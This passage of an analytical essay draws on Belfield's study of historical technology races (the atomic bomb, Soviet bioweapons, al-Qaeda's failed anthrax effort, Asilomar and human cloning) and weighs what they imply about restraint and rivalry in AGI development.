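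Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is a guess which assumes nobody else would have rushed, and the letter alone can't explain so large a speed-up. It initially led to only a few thousand dollars in funding. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. But two refugees from the Nazis had prompted the British work, and they too had warned that Germany might be building a bomb. It is therefore reasonable to blame the haste on fear of Hitler, though not on any single warning.

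Very few people refused to work on the atomic bomb. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. His departure had no visible effect on the project. This fits premise 4 of the selection argument, that others replace those who leave, but so few people left that the premise was hardly tested. The scientists' own fear of a German bomb kept them working, much as fear of Google later led OpenAI's founders to start the company.

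A commenter on Belfield's essay objects that he is judging the scientists with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could exclude a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield largely agrees. He calls the decision to start arguably right given what people knew, but puts more weight on what happened when better information arrived. The project didn't slow down in 1944. Szilárd's petition of July 1945, signed by seventy scientists, asked for restraint in using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached President Truman.

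The "missile gap" followed the same course. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, believed this forecast and worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. A secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years, and the United States didn't slow down after learning the truth.

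Both stories support the view that fear of misuse makes careful people speed up, and they also bear on how long a lead lasts. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American one, with a great deal of help from espionage. Bostrom argues that secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets, since its rivals then have more to steal. If so, a country that is already well ahead gains little by hurrying and mostly speeds up its rivals. He concludes that such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

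### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons", as quoted in *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The country added toxins to the ban in February 1970 and destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, keeping only defensive research. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and many other states.

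The Soviet Union did the opposite. It secretly built up what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind, breaking the treaty it had just signed. At first sight, this is the best example of the selection argument in the history of weapons, because the more scrupulous power left the field and a less scrupulous one took the lead.

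The Soviet biological weapons program was also less careful about accidents. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a scientist at a Soviet weapons institute unknowingly infected himself with plague in the 1930s and travelled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

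But the Soviet programme began in about 1928, according to Zilinskas, long before the Americans ended theirs. Its size and methods changed after the leadership decided, some time between 1969 and 1971, to develop a second generation of weapons. From about 1972, its scientists tried to use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. The reasons for the decision didn't depend on Nixon having stopped the American programme. Zilinskas gives several conditions for it, including the Soviet view of its foreign rivals and the way the state bought weapons. Soviet biology had also fallen behind, and biologists who wanted the new methods found that they could get them by promising the military something in return.

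Some of the Soviet germ warfare programme may have depended on Soviet leaders thinking that the United States hadn't ended its own. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the Soviet programme by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar. They suggest that American intelligence spread false stories after 1969 about a secret American programme, and that Soviet officials believed them. They think the Soviet Union at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Belfield includes the case among his mistaken races.

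If that account is right, Soviet leaders hurried because they feared that the other side was still in the race, which is nearly the reverse of the cause in the selection argument. A renunciation that rivals can't check may not calm them at all, particularly if the country making it is also lying about it. How much this motive mattered compared with the others remains uncertain, because the documents that would settle the question are still classified in Russia.

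Estimates differ on whether other countries filled the gap after the United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme. American officials said that four states had such programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001, which suggests that many did. Leitenberg (2019), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, thinks the later figures were inflated and that the true number was probably four or five throughout the period from the early 1970s to 1989. By his count, almost no new countries started programmes in those years.

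The Soviet lead in germ weapons also brought the country no benefit that historians can identify, and President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. The United States still had nuclear weapons, which made it easier for Nixon to give up germ weapons. Renunciation had a lasting effect on the United States. Belfield observes that a large group of Soviet officials and scientists had a stake in their programme's growth and lobbied for it, while the equivalent group in America disappeared. A company that closed its AGI project might likewise find it hard to restart, because the people who would argue for doing so would have left.

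### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

A warning about misuse can also reach the people it is about. After Kabul fell in 2001, a journalist there bought a computer that had belonged to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. It held a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, who had been reading a book on chemical and biological weapons. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2010) quotes his remark that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly said how easily people could make such weapons from ordinary materials.

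Bostrom calls this danger an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has to search countless possible methods for a good one. Public discussion of a particularly effective method narrows the search, even if every fact in it was already in print. The more closely a country's debate focuses on its worst vulnerabilities, the more useful it is to an enemy.

American officials had publicized chemical and biological weapons in ways al-Qaeda could have noticed. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its people. A photograph of that broadcast was allegedly found later in Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission, President Clinton's speeches on terrorism also dwelt on chemical and biological weapons in the hands of groups rather than states,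 and he deliberately said little about Osama bin Laden to avoid giving him publicity. The speeches may still have created an attention hazard by publicizing the weapons.

Leitenberg states flatly that the "severely overheated discussion" in the United States provoked al-Qaeda's effort. The message is good evidence for this, since Zawahiri had no reason to flatter his enemies in private. But George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear effort as another possible motive. Pita and Gunaratna also report that al-Qaeda had set up a committee for such weapons when it formalised its structure in the early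 1990s, years before Cohen's broadcast. The warnings therefore probably had more influence on which weapon the group tried than on whether it wanted one.

The exaggerated warnings that drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons may also have persuaded it to try making them with far too little money and skill. Zawahiri had picked up the idea that these weapons were easy to make, but his people found that they weren't. The programme, which killed nobody, began in May 1999 with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him. The second had only a bachelor's degree, and he had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar when the Americans invaded.

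Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an enemy who discovers the secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. Calls to ban a weapon can also draw attention to it. A comment on Belfield's essay repeats the story that Japan began its biological weapons programme between the wars because Westerners were writing about the need to prohibit such weapons. Bostrom expects that studying dangers usually reduces them, though he presents this as something one likes to believe, not as a finding.

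Responding to a warning can create new dangers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked for 27 years at the US Army's institute for defence against such diseases. Leitenberg argues that the $64 billion the government later appropriated for biodefence increased the risk of biological weapons spreading. More money pays for more laboratories and gives more people the training and germs that al-Qaeda lacked.

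### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford, who pioneered the method, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments of this kind until somebody had assessed the risks.

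As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with a set of precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and scientists agreed to rule out a few experiments entirely. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made these precautions a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

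Several features of the case worked against the outcome the selection argument predicts, in which a careless laboratory uses the pause to get ahead. The pause lasted only about seven months. Berg and the other leaders of the field were giving up their own experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on a handful of public funders, and a scientist who ignored the pause risked being unable to publish. Caution also led quickly to a common rule.

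Competition made the rule harder to keep once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and afterwards destroyed the results. The following year, a Harvard team that wanted to use the human gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech, a new company in California, won the race. Its partners built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines treated such DNA much more leniently. Human insulin became the first drug from this technology to reach the market. The rule had favoured the group that found a way around it, but that group happened not to be careless, since its method was if anything safer than Harvard's.

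Asilomar is weaker evidence about misuse. Its organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Berg and the rest of the open research community kept their promise to hold back. Meanwhile, scientists in a secret Soviet weapons programme, which had made no such promise, were already planning to use genetic engineering.

### How far the cases carry over to AGI

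People remember these few cases because something dramatic happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful scientists have held back in forty fields, and in four of them a careless rival went ahead and made headlines. Anyone listing famous examples would find those four, add Asilomar as a success, and conclude that restraint fails four times out of five, when the true figure is one in ten. A commenter raised a similar objection to Belfield, pointing out that he had barely discussed races in which people underestimated their rivals, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build its bomb. Belfield replied that he meant to show only that mistaken races happen, not that they are the usual kind.

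After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, nearly all reputable researchers refused to try cloning a person. A few less reputable and less careful ones said they would, but as far as anyone can tell, none succeeded. In December 2002, a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence, and nobody has confirmed one since.

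The ability to do the work matters at least as much for AGI. He Jiankui needed a clinic and a small team, and Iseman needed two balloons. A developer of frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars, so only another rich company or a state can replace a company that withdraws; an individual can't. Such rivals exist, which they didn't in human cloning, but there are few enough that a government can know who they are.

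The prize for moving first differs even more between these cases and AGI. Nobody gained lasting power by editing the genes of twins or releasing a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The atomic bomb comes closest to AGI, but the American monopoly on it ended after four years. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether an AGI lead would give more lasting power. Some analysts think espionage would soon erase the lead, or that rivals could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If they are wrong and the first developer could dominate everyone else, the prize would be unlike any in these cases, and the early movers' failure to keep a lead in other fields would be little reason to expect the same of AGI.

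The cases differ in what people feared, which matters for warnings about misuse. At Asilomar, people mainly feared accidents and slowed down, whereas before the Manhattan Project, and to some extent in the Soviet Union after 1969, people feared what an enemy would do with a working weapon and built more weapons. Two examples can't establish a rule, especially since both involved governments preparing for war, but they better fit the view that fear of misuse makes developers speed up than the view that it drives them away.

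Both of those races also rested partly on a mistake about the rival, and such mistakes may be harder to correct with AI. By 1961 American intelligence could count Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are often wrong. Belfield suggests watching what can still be seen from outside, such as computing power, government spending and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. Flerov worked out what the Americans were doing from the halt in publishing alone, although he used that knowledge to start a race.
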